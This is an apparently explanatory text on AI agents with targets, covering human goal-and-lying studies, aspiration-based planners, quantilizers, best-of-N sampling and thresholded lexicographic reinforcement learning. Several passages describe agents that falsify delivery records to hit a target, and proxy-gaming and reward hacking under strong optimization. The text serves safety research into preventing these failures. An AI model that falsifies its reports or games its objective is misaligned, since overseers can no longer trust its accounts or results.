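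Maximizing the probability that the total reward reaches a target is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. When rewards are whole numbers, Xu and Mannor solve the problem by turning it into an ordinary Markov decision process. They add the running total to the state and give a single reward of 1 at the end if the total has reached the target. A standard reinforcement learner whose only reward is a 1 for success at the end is therefore already maximizing its probability of success.

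Planners who build such agents sometimes add cost as a secondary concern. The usual criterion ranks the probability of reaching the goal strictly above expected cost. As with other strict priorities, the secondary concern then does little to restrain an agent that is behind its target. Freire and Delgado's *GUBS* describes this criterion and offers a utility-based alternative.

### Goals, risk and lying in people

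Experiments on people have found similar behaviour. *Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making* (Larrick, Heath and Wu, 2009) examined how specific, challenging goals affect risk-taking. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), a review, reports that people with such goals chose riskier gambles than people with easier or vaguer ones. In negotiations, goals led people to make larger demands, which destroyed value. The review also describes other experiments in which ambitious goals made negotiators more likely to end with no deal.

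Taking more risk when below a goal is not necessarily a mistake. *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals* tested people who had to reach a minimum over a series of risky choices, and found that their decisions were close to optimal.

Workplace evidence points to more caution. *Partition at Your Own Risk* (2023) studied 20,133 employees at 18 large firms, who chose their own goals in a scheme that paid only if they reached them. Nearly half chose lower goals than an expected-value calculation predicts. People who set their own goals can avoid ending up far below them, but an AI agent usually has to work with the target its designer picked.

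A person or an agent that can't reach a target may also claim to have reached it. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds to make words from seven letters. One group was told only to do its best. The other two had a goal of nine words per round, which about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study, and students in one of these groups also earned $2 each time they met the goal. The students then checked their own work and reported whether they had made nine valid words. They believed that nobody could link their reports to their workbooks, but each student had different letters in a final round, which let the researchers match the two.

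| | Do your best | Unpaid goal | Paid goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Overstated rounds among those with eight valid words | 15% (4 of 27) | 34% (10 of 29) | 48% (16 of 33) |

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference. Students without a goal understated their results about as often as they overstated them, while students with goals erred mainly in their own favour. But the gap between the unpaid goal and no goal was barely significant in a one-sided test, and the gap between the paid and unpaid goals wasn't significant. The goals also didn't significantly increase the number of valid words, though Schweitzer and colleagues think the one-minute limit may have hidden a benefit.

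The students lied mostly when they were close to the target. Those who overstated their count in some rounds and reported honestly in others averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they overstated and 5.0 in the honest rounds. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and that a narrow miss is more painful to admit.

An AI agent could show the same pattern without any feelings about it. Suppose meeting a target of 100 parcels earns 10 points and each parcel falsely marked as delivered carries an expected penalty of 1 point. An agent with 95 deliveries gains a net 5 points by falsifying the last five. With 80 deliveries, it would incur 20 points in penalties to earn 10, so it reports honestly. With no penalty, it would falsify deliveries however far it was from the target. Spreading the 10 points evenly over the 100 parcels removes the incentive to lie, because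 each false entry would earn 0.1 points and lose 1.

Researchers still disagree about how much harm goals do. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who reviewed nearly 400 studies in 1990, hold that harder goals improve performance as long as people are committed, able and free of conflicting goals. *Goals Gone Wild* argues that this literature has largely ignored the damage, and supports the charge partly with business disasters such as that of Continental Illinois, a bank whose chairman announced in 1976 that within five years its lending would match that of any other bank. The bank bought very risky loans, and the government eventually had to bail it out. Locke and Latham replied with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* (2009) and then with *Science and Ethics* (2009), which discussed what should count as evidence against goal setting. Their critics responded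 in *Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* that goals are like a potent medication, with real benefits and systematic harms.

Cases like Continental Illinois are weak evidence, since banks without such goals also fail. The word experiment is stronger evidence because it compares groups doing the same task. Its results are also compatible with Locke and Latham's findings, because a goal that makes people work harder can also make some of them lie.

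A designer can't use these results to predict how often an AI system would gamble or cheat. About 70% of the students with a paid goal never overstated a result, and only one took money for a round without claiming to have earned it. Guilt, pride or habit may have held the others back, but an AI system has only the restraints that its objective and training provide. The experiments do suggest that a target can tempt agents who have other values, even when they earn no money for reaching it. For an agent that actually maximizes a step-shaped score, the mathematics is better evidence of how it would behave than any study of students.

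### Giving the agent something to lose

The most direct remedy is a penalty that grows with the shortfall, as in goal programming. Let the gambler choose between keeping $25 and a single gamble that ends with either $100 or nothing. The shape of the penalty determines how good the gamble has to be:

| What the agent minimizes | Chance of $100 at which it takes the gamble |
|---|---|
| Probability of missing $100 | Anything above 0% |
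| Expected shortfall | Above 25% |
| Expected squared shortfall | Above 43.75% |

With an ordinary shortfall penalty, the gambler rejects bold play at the roulette table because its 22% chance of success is below the 25% needed to justify it. With a squared penalty, the gambler also rejects some gambles that would make money on average.

Such penalties can be wrong when missing the target narrowly is as bad as missing it by a lot. Suppose the driver must reach the airport within 60 minutes. The motorway takes 50 minutes with probability 0.6 and 120 minutes otherwise, while the back road always takes 65. The driver is 24 minutes late on average by the motorway and 5 by the back road, so an agent that minimizes expected lateness takes the back road and is certain to miss the plane.

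An uncertain target can have the same effect as a growing penalty. If the target is the lower of two random numbers between 0 and 100, low targets are more likely than high ones, which makes the agent's utility curve concave, and the agent ranks gambles exactly as it would under the squared penalty. But the agent then has little reason to finish, because 90 parcels already score 0.99 and the last ten add only 0.01. The remedy also fails if the agent learns the target before it acts, because its utility is then a step function again.

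A designer can instead keep the target and add a floor. Suppose the gambler must never fall below $20. The gambler then has only $5 available to bet, and the best chance of reaching $100 drops from 22% to about 5%. If the floor is another goal rather than a strict limit, it needs enough weight to stop the agent from risking it. With 1 point for reaching $100 and 0.1 for ending with at least $20, staking everything scores about 0.25 and protecting the floor scores 0.15, so the agent still stakes everything. An agent that has already fallen below the floor has a new reason to gamble, because winning could bring it back up to the floor.

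Ermon, Gomes and colleagues combine a curved utility function with a guaranteed minimum in *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees*. Their approach suits problems where some plan can provide the guarantee, but no plan can if every action carries a small risk of disaster.

Xu and Mannor also consider maximizing the expected total while requiring a minimum probability of success. In their two-step example, a required probability of 50% lets the agent always play safe. At 60%, it gambles with 40% probability after a loss, and its average total falls to −0.1. The designer can therefore limit the agent's gambling only by accepting a lower chance of success. No policy can meet a requirement of 80%, since the best possible chance is 75%.

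Lowering an unreachable target can remove the reason to gamble. Simon's decision-makers lower their aspirations when good options turn out to be scarce, and LiCalzi likewise expects the most likely target to shift as people learn more. But the reduction has to be large enough. The gambler can stop if the target drops from $100 to $25, but if it drops only to $50, the best strategy is still to stake everything, with a 47% chance of success.

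A rule that lowers targets automatically can also reward failure. If a broken van reduces the day's target from 100 parcels to 80, an agent that expects to deliver 85 gains by breaking a van. The designer can tie reductions to events the agent can't influence, such as the weather, or give less credit for meeting the lower target. Half credit for keeping $25 would keep the gambler away from the roulette table, but it would also make the gambler turn down a 45% chance of $100.

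## Can an agent be built that does not maximize?

The remedies for gambling change what an agent maximizes, but the agent still looks for the plan with the highest score. Two designs drop that search. An aspiration-based planner keeps the expected totals of several attributes, which the designer measures, within a range. It can use other criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. A quantilizer picks at random from the higher-scoring actions that a trusted source would take, which limits harm that nobody measures.

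### Passing an aspiration forward

SatisfIA, a project of about 15 part-time volunteers, developed the planner in stages. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* presents the simplest version, using the example of a robot butler that fetches apples. Suppose the butler's aspiration is to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

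1. Working backwards from the end of the day, the butler computes the lowest and highest expected total that each action allows. Walking allows 3 to 6 apples, the bus 2 to 4, and staying at home exactly 0.
2. It moves the aspiration to the nearest value within each action's range. This gives 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying at home.
3. It picks one action whose value is at or below 2.5 and one whose value is at or above it, then draws between them with probabilities that average to 2.5. With staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6.
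4. It passes the action's value on to the next state, keeping the same relative position in the new range. After walking, the aspiration is 3, the bottom of the market's range, so the butler buys one pack.

If the butler considers the bus in step 3, it takes the bus for certain, because 2.5 lies in that action's range of 2 to 4. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range, on reaching the market the butler aspires to 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. It then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, the aspiration drops to 0. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, as required.

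The proof that this always works also goes backwards, starting from the last decision. There, the probabilities in step 3 are chosen to give the right average. At earlier decisions, step 4 rescales one range linearly to fit another, which preserves averages. So if the butler's model of the world is correct and the aspiration lies between the lowest and highest attainable totals, the expected total equals the aspiration.

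A much cruder method gives the same guarantee. The butler could toss a biased coin in the morning and then either maximize or minimize the number of apples all day:

| Method | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Take the bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 |
| Maximize or minimize | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 2.5 |

With apples, the last method is merely wasteful, but the same post warns that a system told to restore the pre-industrial average temperature could use that method to randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

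The better algorithm can still produce extreme behavior. If step 2 moves the aspiration to the end of an action's range and the agent takes that action, the agent behaves exactly like a maximizer or minimizer from then on. For instance, after walking to the market, the butler buys as few apples as it can. A designer can make this behavior less extreme by computing the ranges from two moderate policies instead of the most extreme ones. Accepting a range of totals also helps. If any total from 2 to 3 apples is acceptable, the butler can walk to the market and buy one pack every time.

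### Several attributes at once

Dima, Fischer and colleagues extend the method to any number of attributes in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024, slightly corrected in 2025). The user specifies an aspiration set of acceptable combinations of expected totals. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. In one of their examples, the user wants 10 pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The planner never adds the attributes up into a single score, because the shape of the set already defines the acceptable trade-offs.

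With two attributes, the attainable expected totals form a polygon instead of an interval, and the polygon can have an enormous number of corners. The planner therefore works with a triangle inside it. The corners of the triangle are the expected totals of three reference policies, chosen so that the triangle overlaps the aspiration set. With d attributes, it needs d + 1 reference policies. At each state, it then does the following:

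1. For each corner of the triangle, it finds the actions that can shift the expected totals from the centre of the aspiration set towards that corner.
2. It picks one candidate from each of these groups, plus one free candidate from among all the actions.
3. For each candidate, it slides a copy of the aspiration set until the copy fits inside what that action can achieve, shrinking the copy if necessary.
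4. It computes probabilities for the candidates so that the weighted mixture of the copies lies inside the original set, giving the free candidate as much probability as possible.
5. It draws a candidate, carries out the action, and fits that action's copy into the range of the state that follows.

Suppose the parcel depot's agent has one decision left in the day. The aspiration set is 90 to 110 deliveries and 45 to 55 units of energy. The three reference plans deliver 60 parcels using 30 units, 140 parcels using 50 units, and 100 parcels using 70 units. The free candidate delivers 120 parcels using 55 units, which is 10 parcels too many. To bring the average down to 110, the agent mixes in the 60-parcel plan, because it can do this with the least probability. The agent takes the free candidate with probability 5/6 and the 60-parcel plan with probability 1/6, for an average of 110 parcels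 and about 51 units of energy. If the free candidate had delivered 100 parcels using 50 units, it would have needed no correction, and the agent would have taken it for certain.

The expected totals are guaranteed to land in the aspiration set if the model is correct and the reference triangle overlaps the set. Dima and colleagues prove that suitable reference policies exist whenever the aspiration is attainable. Their proof covers finite environments in which the agent can never return to an earlier state. A task with a deadline satisfies this condition if the clock is part of the state.

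The method is also fast enough to be practical in moderately large models. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. After that, the time per decision grows in proportion to the number of actions. If the aspiration set is a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart), the time per decision also grows at most with the fourth power of the number of attributes, so doubling the attributes could mean 16 times as much work.

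Finding the reference policies is the only step without a proven time limit. Dima and colleagues tested it on random environments with ten steps, two actions per state and two possible results per action, which gives about a million final states. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of attributes, d, from one to eight. The search took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, so fewer than 17 with eight attributes. They also illustrated the whole planner with a single episode on a 5-by-5 grid, in which the aspiration set shrank smoothly to a point still inside the original set. These tests show that the planner is workable, but they don't measure whether it behaves more safely than a maximizer.

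### What an average leaves open

An expected total of 10 doesn't require a total near 10, since a 1% chance of 1,000 and a 99% chance of 0 also average 10. The depot's agent has the same problem on a small scale, since it delivers either 120 parcels or 60, both outside the range of 90 to 110. For attributes such as near misses, a limit on the average could allow a rare disaster if enough other days were quiet.

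The designer can close part of this gap within the planner's framework. If an attribute is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected total is the event's probability, so the designer can limit that probability. For example, requiring at most a 0.1% chance that the total exceeds 20 would rule out the 1% chance of 1,000, and the planner's guarantee would cover this requirement too. However, the state has to include the running total, and the designer has to think of the event beforehand.

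Variance is a more general measure. If the agent could keep its total at an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, Chebyshev's inequality would limit the chance of a total of 1,000 or more to about 4 in a million. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing candidate actions that keep the variance low, but their guarantee doesn't limit it.

They also propose two criteria aimed at safety. *Disordering potential* measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to or malfunctioned. It is the largest entropy (a standard measure of unpredictability) that any policy could produce from the present state. In a world without chance, it depends only on the number of futures the agent can bring about. An agent that can choose among 1,024 futures has a disordering potential of 10 bits, and one that can choose among 4 has 2 bits. Avoiding states with high disordering potential is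 loosely related to avoiding power.

The other criterion is the distance between the agent's behaviour and a default policy, which might come from observing people at the same task. If dispatchers rarely falsify the depot's record, this criterion would penalize a plan that does. Without a criterion of this kind, the planner would not penalize a false record of 100 deliveries.

Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing these measures, since that would bring back the extreme choices they want to avoid. Instead, their agent is less likely to choose an action the higher its combined risk score. They consider random choice useful in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That is plausible when few of the listed actions are harmful, but not for the agent that listed nine ways to falsify the record and one honest plan.

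### Learning instead of planning

A planner needs a model of what each action leads to, but many AI systems have to learn by trial and error instead. *Aspiration based Q learning* reports early experiments from a two-month internship with SatisfIA. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action in each state, and an ordinary Q-learner then takes the action with the highest estimate. The simplest alternative is to aim, at every step, for a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. This converges for any λ, but λ is not a reliable guide to the total reward. In one small example the expected total is 20λ², so aiming halfway at each step yields 5 on average, when the maximum is 20.

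The experiments then passed a target for the whole task from step to step, much as the butler does. This worked in repeated choices between slot machines but was weak in harder environments. An ordinary Q-learner only has to rank its actions correctly, but an agent that aims for a given total needs accurate estimates of how much reward its actions lead to. When its estimates were too low, the agent took the most rewarding actions early on, overshot, and later learned to avoid reward towards the end of the task. Subtracting each reward from the target was more stable, but it doesn't guarantee that the average total will match the target. If the target is 10 and the agent has an even chance of getting 15 at once or reaching exactly 10, the average is 12.5, because the agent cannot give back the extra 5. Dima and colleagues nevertheless describe later preliminary results with a single attribute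 as encouraging.

Other learning methods use aspiration levels to control exploration. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024), the agent explores more while its results are below the target. Once it reaches the target, it settles on the action with the highest estimated value, so it still maximizes. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) analyses a related rule and finds that exploration never settles if the target is unattainable. In the paper's simulations, lowering the target in response to evidence reduced the losses.

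### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 at MIRI, an AI safety research institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. Professional traders seldom crash the market, so their ordinary behaviour contains information about what to avoid, even if nobody has written it down.

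A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source would take each action, and a proxy that ranks the actions. It keeps the best-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and draws from them in proportion to their base probabilities. If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it always takes the best-ranked action that the base distribution contains.

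Three lines are enough to derive the limit on harm. Let h(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never negative and which nobody needs to be able to measure:

1. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it to 1 multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. All other actions get probability 0 and the one at the cut-off gets less than the full factor, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
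2. Multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all actions: Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).
3. The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution.

An agent with q = 0.1 therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of its base distribution, however bad the proxy is.

The example of the model with three possible answers shows the effect of q. The proxy ranks the bad answer C highest, but C makes up only 2% of the model's usual output. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives C 20% of the time and the good answer A otherwise, so average acceptability is 0.80, compared with 0.74 before optimization. With q = 0.05, average acceptability falls to 0.70. With q = 0.02, the agent always gives C, as the maximizer does, and scores 0.40.

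### A target is a choice of q

Suppose an agent draws plans from the base distribution and carries out the first one that meets a target t. Its choice follows the base distribution restricted to plans that meet the target. These plans are also the top of the ranking, so the agent is a quantilizer with

q = P(a base plan meets t)

The earlier rule of accepting any answer with a proxy reward of at least 0.6 was a quantilizer with q = 0.51, because the model gave A or C 51% of the time. A harder target makes q smaller, which weakens the limit on harm.

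Suppose the base distribution comes from the plans of the depot's experienced dispatchers. The number of parcels delivered under their honest plans is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. On one day in 10,000, someone falsifies the record to show enough deliveries to meet any target.

| Target for deliveries | Base probability of meeting it (q) | Limit on harm, relative to the base | Chance that the agent falsifies the record |
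|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2 times | 0.02% |
| 110 | 16% | 6 times | 0.06% |
| 120 | 2.3% | 44 times | 0.4% |
| 130 | 0.14% | 690 times | 7% |
| 140 | 0.013% | 7,600 times | 76% |

The agent and the dispatchers are the same in every row. At 140, most of the plans that pass rely on a false record. A designer can therefore set a target by checking how often trusted people reach it and multiplying the harm they cause accordingly.

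A target in the middle of normal practice adds very little harm. The dispatchers deliver between 90 and 110 parcels on about 68% of days. An agent that draws its plans only from those days is a quantilizer that ranks plans by how close they come to 100, and it causes at most about 1.5 times the usual harm.

Drawing plans until one passes takes 1/q attempts on average, or about 690 for a target of 130. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes a more direct method, in which a generative model trained to imitate the base distribution produces actions conditioned on a high score. The quality of the base distribution and the amount of computation required remain difficulties.

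### When the bound holds

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the problem by splitting true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden reward, which can be negative. The demonstrations' average hidden loss must be at most k. If the hidden reward is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q, and no other strategy gives a better guarantee in this case.

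A sensible q balances the gain in proxy reward against k/q. With the honest dispatchers and a hidden loss worth 1 parcel a day:

| q | Expected deliveries | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 2 | 106 |
| 0.2 | 114 | 5 | 109 |
| 0.1 | 117.5 | 10 | 107.5 |
| 0.01 | 127 | 100 | 27 |

Expected deliveries grow slowly as q falls, while the possible loss grows in proportion to 1/q. Moderate selection therefore gives the best guarantee here.

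The guarantee weakens if base actions also have hidden benefits. Suppose 99% of them do 1 unit of hidden good and the other 1% do 99 units of hidden harm. These effects average to zero across the base distribution, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may draw only from the harmful 1% and do 99 units of harm every time. Carey's extended bound allows for this by subtracting a further (1 − q)/q times the largest possible hidden benefit, which is exactly 99 units in this example.

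If hidden benefits have no upper limit, quantilizing is no longer the best choice. Either pure imitation or pure maximization then offers a better guarantee if hidden losses are limited, and only pure imitation offers any guarantee if they are not. The bound is therefore more useful for a routine task, where the worst thing the objective omits is some harm that people normally avoid, than for a task whose value comes mainly from effects nobody measures.

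### Tests of quantilizers

Carey tested the idea in three modified simulations:

- **Mountain Car.** A car should reach a finishing line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right.
- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward.
- **Video Pinball.** The proxy is the game's score, while the true reward also penalizes trapping the ball between two bumpers.

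People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations respectively. Networks then learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward, in some runs only the top 1%. These networks were compared with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy and a network that imitated all the demonstrations.

The maximizer gamed the proxy in all three simulations, and the quantilizers beat it on true reward every time. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and even in Video Pinball, the only one of the three where the theory provides a guarantee.

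One possible reason is that a strict cut-off leaves few examples to learn from. The top 1% of 380 demonstrations is about four games. A network trained on so few games only approximates a quantilizer, and the bound doesn't cover its mistakes. The experiments date from 2019 and used small networks, so they are weak evidence about how the method would work with current models.

Recent research has focused on a similar method called best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the N, so its probability of being chosen is at most N times its probability in a single draw. Expected harm is therefore at most N times that of the model's ordinary output, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. In the three-answer example, average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84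 with four, then falls to 0.47 with a hundred.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds this rise and fall in true reward and offers a way to tune the amount of selection. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also treat the decline at large N as a form of reward hacking and propose pessimism about the proxy as a remedy. But Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, point out that the more cautious methods often stifle the exploration needed to find very good answers.

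### Objections to quantilizers

The whole guarantee depends on the base distribution, which has to be safe and contain useful actions. Records of human dispatchers' decisions may meet both conditions for a parcel depot, but for a task no human has done, there may be nothing to imitate. A distribution of random actions is easy to specify, but it would almost never produce a successful plan, so q would have to be tiny. A learned model of human behaviour can also be wrong about rare actions, which matter most when q is small.

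Small risks also add up over repeated choices. With a target of 120 deliveries, the chance of at least one false record in 100 days is about 36%, compared with 1% for the dispatchers. The problem gets much worse when a harmful plan takes several steps. Suppose a plan needs ten steps, each with a base probability of 10%. The trusted source would complete it once in ten billion attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 could complete it every time, if the proxy ranked each step highest. Quantilizing over whole plans could raise the probability only tenfold, to one in a billion. But the number of whole plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this approach soon becomes impractical unless a generative model can produce good plans directly.

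A more basic objection concerns how much optimization a quantilizer can do. It applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is 10 bits when q is 1/1,024. If success needs far more than that, the agent will fail. If a few bits are enough to describe a dangerous plan, such as "run this program", this limit provides little protection. With some base distributions, a quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer that may only output short plans, and researchers have long regarded restricted output as an insufficient safeguard.

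This objection is strongest when the base distribution favours plans simply because they are short. Dispatchers don't choose plans that way. Starting a powerful optimizer may be easy to describe, yet they might do it less than once in a billion days. The strength of the argument from few bits therefore depends on the choice of base distribution. The argument also shows that quantilizers suit tasks where the agent needs to do somewhat better than people, and are unlikely to produce a breakthrough that people would almost never reach.

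### Choosing between the two designs

| | Aspiration-based planner | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | A model of the environment and a set of acceptable expected totals | A trusted base distribution and a proxy that ranks actions |
| Guarantee | Expected totals of the measured attributes stay in the set | Expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base, even if nobody measures it |
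| Main gap | Extreme outcomes that average out, and anything unmeasured | Harm in the base distribution, and choices that compound |
| Loss of performance | Gains outside the aspiration set | Plans that the trusted source would almost never try |

A designer worried about a bad proxy needs something closer to the quantilizer's guarantee, because it covers harms the designer forgot. The planner's guarantee is more useful when the attributes themselves matter and the model is good, as with the temperature of a vaccine shipment. The planner also handles several attributes without a ranking, while a quantilizer needs some rule for ordering plans.

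A designer could combine their strengths by having the agent draw complete plans from trusted dispatchers and keep only those predicted to meet every target. If 20% of the plans qualify, expected harm is at most five times that of the dispatchers' usual plans. Unlike the planner, this agent wouldn't offset a day with 120 deliveries against one with 60, because each plan has to qualify on its own. If only one plan in a million qualifies, the limit on expected harm rises to a million times the dispatchers' level, and the designer would do better to relax the targets than to let the agent keep drawing.

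## Can learning agents be trained on thresholds and priorities?

A reinforcement learner can work without the model of the environment that an aspiration-based planner needs or the trusted source of actions that a quantilizer needs. Researchers have trained such learners on thresholds and strict priorities since the late 1990s, mostly in small simulated worlds. The agents can learn to follow the priority order, but the most direct training method fails on some very simple tasks, and later methods also fail in some cases.

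### Clip, then compare

The usual objective is thresholded lexicographic ordering, which extends the earlier rule of a fixed safety threshold to any number of objectives. The designer ranks the objectives and gives each one except the last a threshold t. To compare two policies, the agent clips each expected total x except the last to min(x, t), then compares the totals in order of priority. An "at most" limit can be turned into a threshold by negating the attribute, so "at most 2 near misses" becomes "at least −2".

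This is lexicographic goal programming, except that the last objective has no target. The agent still maximizes that objective, so using a bad proxy for it remains dangerous.

### Why good sub-plans don't add up to a good plan

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári adapted Q-learning to this order in 1998. The agent keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. In each state it keeps the actions whose estimate for the top objective reaches the threshold, or only the best ones if none does. It then filters the remaining actions in the same way for each later objective in turn. Vamplew and colleagues tested the method in 2011 and found that it did much better than a weighted sum when no set of weights would select the best compromises. It did worse when rewards arrived along the way instead of only at the end.

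The reason lies in the Bellman equation, on which ordinary Q-learning rests:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number usually just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The equation lets an agent solve a long task backwards from the end, because the best way to continue from a state is the same however the agent got there. When the objective sets a threshold on total reward, the best way to continue also depends on how much reward the agent has already earned.

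Suppose the depot's agent makes one round in the morning and one in the afternoon. It must deliver at least 100 parcels in total and, as a second priority, use as little energy as possible. A long morning round delivers 70 parcels and uses 30 units of energy, while a short one delivers 40 and uses 15. A long afternoon round delivers 60 parcels and uses 30 units, while a short one delivers 30 and uses 10.

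| Morning | Afternoon | Parcels | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | 130 | 60 |
| Long | Short | 100 | 40 |
| Short | Long | 100 | 45 |
| Short | Short | 70 | 25 |

The best plan is a long morning round and a short afternoon round, which together use 40 units of energy. An agent that works backwards from the afternoon never finds this plan. At noon, it compares the long round's 60 parcels with the short round's 30. Neither reaches the threshold of 100, so it chooses the long round. With that choice fixed, either morning round brings the day's total to at least 100, so the agent chooses the short one because it uses less energy. The resulting plan uses 45 units.

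Lowering the threshold to 30 at noon can make the result worse. Both afternoon rounds now meet the threshold, so the agent will take the short one. But its estimate for the short morning is still 40 + 60 = 100, because the Bellman equation assumes it will take the afternoon round that delivers the most parcels. The agent therefore chooses the short morning, then the short afternoon, and misses the target with 70 parcels, although the other three plans meet it.

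Gábor and colleagues also clipped the estimates during learning, which happens to fix this last case. The noon estimate becomes 30, so the short morning is worth only 70 and the agent rejects it. But the designer would have to know in advance that 30 is the right threshold for noon. Li and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the clipped equation is only an approximation, and that the policies it produces can be arbitrarily bad even when some policy meets the threshold from every state.

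Clipping also makes the method sensitive to noise. Suppose a collision gives a reward of −1, the threshold is −0.5 and γ is 0.99. By Li and Czarnecki's formula, underestimating a value by more than about 0.005 distorts the learned values of safe states, and neural networks are rarely that accurate.

### Agents that never reach the goal

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, sorted tasks by the kinds of objective they contain, to find out where thresholded Q-learning works:

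| Objective with a threshold | Last objective | Thresholded Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pays only at the end of the task | Rewards finishing, such as saving time | Worked in Vamplew and colleagues' test |
| Counts only at the end, without pushing the agent to finish | Not specified | Worked in Li and Czarnecki's driving test |
| Pays or costs along the way | Any | Fails |
| Pays for reaching a goal | Gives no reason to finish, such as avoiding damage | Fails |

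The successes are single cases, so they don't guarantee that the method works for the whole class. Tercan and Prabhu discovered the case in the last row, which describes a very common kind of task, in which the agent should reach a destination and, as a second priority, do no damage on the way.

They demonstrate the failure in a small maze. The goal is two steps from the start, with a bad tile in between, and a four-step detour avoids the tile. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the first step of the direct route is worth 0.9 and the first step of the detour is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. The threshold must be 0.73 or lower for the agent to consider the detour. But when the agent is next to the goal, walking into the wall is worth 0.9, because that value is calculated as if the agent will step to the goal on the next move. Walking into the wall therefore also passes the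 threshold, and it does no damage. The same is true on every later move, so the rule never makes the agent finish.

With a higher threshold, the agent takes the shortest route straight over the bad tile. No single threshold gives the sensible path.

A second maze has four rows of bad tiles. The first and last rows carry a penalty of 5, the middle two carry a penalty of 4, and going around any row takes two extra steps. A designer might reasonably want the agent to avoid the worse rows and cross the milder ones. But estimates rise as the agent gets closer to the goal, so a threshold low enough to allow the first detour also allows all the later ones, and the agent avoids all four rows.

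Tercan and Prabhu also tried a fix that bases the estimates on the action the agent would actually take, given all its objectives. The estimates no longer wrongly assume that the agent will finish on its next move, but they now rise and fall in a cycle. Once the estimated value of walking into the wall passes the threshold, the agent may keep doing it, which lowers the estimate. When the estimate drops below the threshold, the agent goes to the goal again, the estimate recovers, and the cycle restarts.

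### Keeping a running total

A more reliable fix is to include the running total in the state. Being at the depot at noon with 30 parcels left is then a different state from being there at noon with 60 left. The agent takes the short round in the first state and the long round in the second, and working backwards gives the best plan. Xu and Mannor used the same method for agents that maximize their chance of reaching a target.

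Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver whose company refunds road tolls up to a fixed budget. The state records how much of the budget is left. If the tolls stay within budget, the driver's reward at the end of the trip is the pleasure of the destination. Otherwise, it is a penalty of λ for each dollar overspent. Tercan and Prabhu prove that this single reward ranks trips in the same order as the original two objectives, so ordinary learning methods and their convergence proofs apply again.

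The proof compares trips whose results are known. When results are uncertain, λ becomes an exchange rate between pleasure and overspending. For example, with λ = 1, an agent might choose between a destination that gives a pleasure of 10 and never breaks the budget, and another that gives 20 but has a 10% chance of overspending by $30. The second scores 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15, so the agent chooses it. A designer who wants the budget to have strict priority over pleasure therefore can't rely on this reward.

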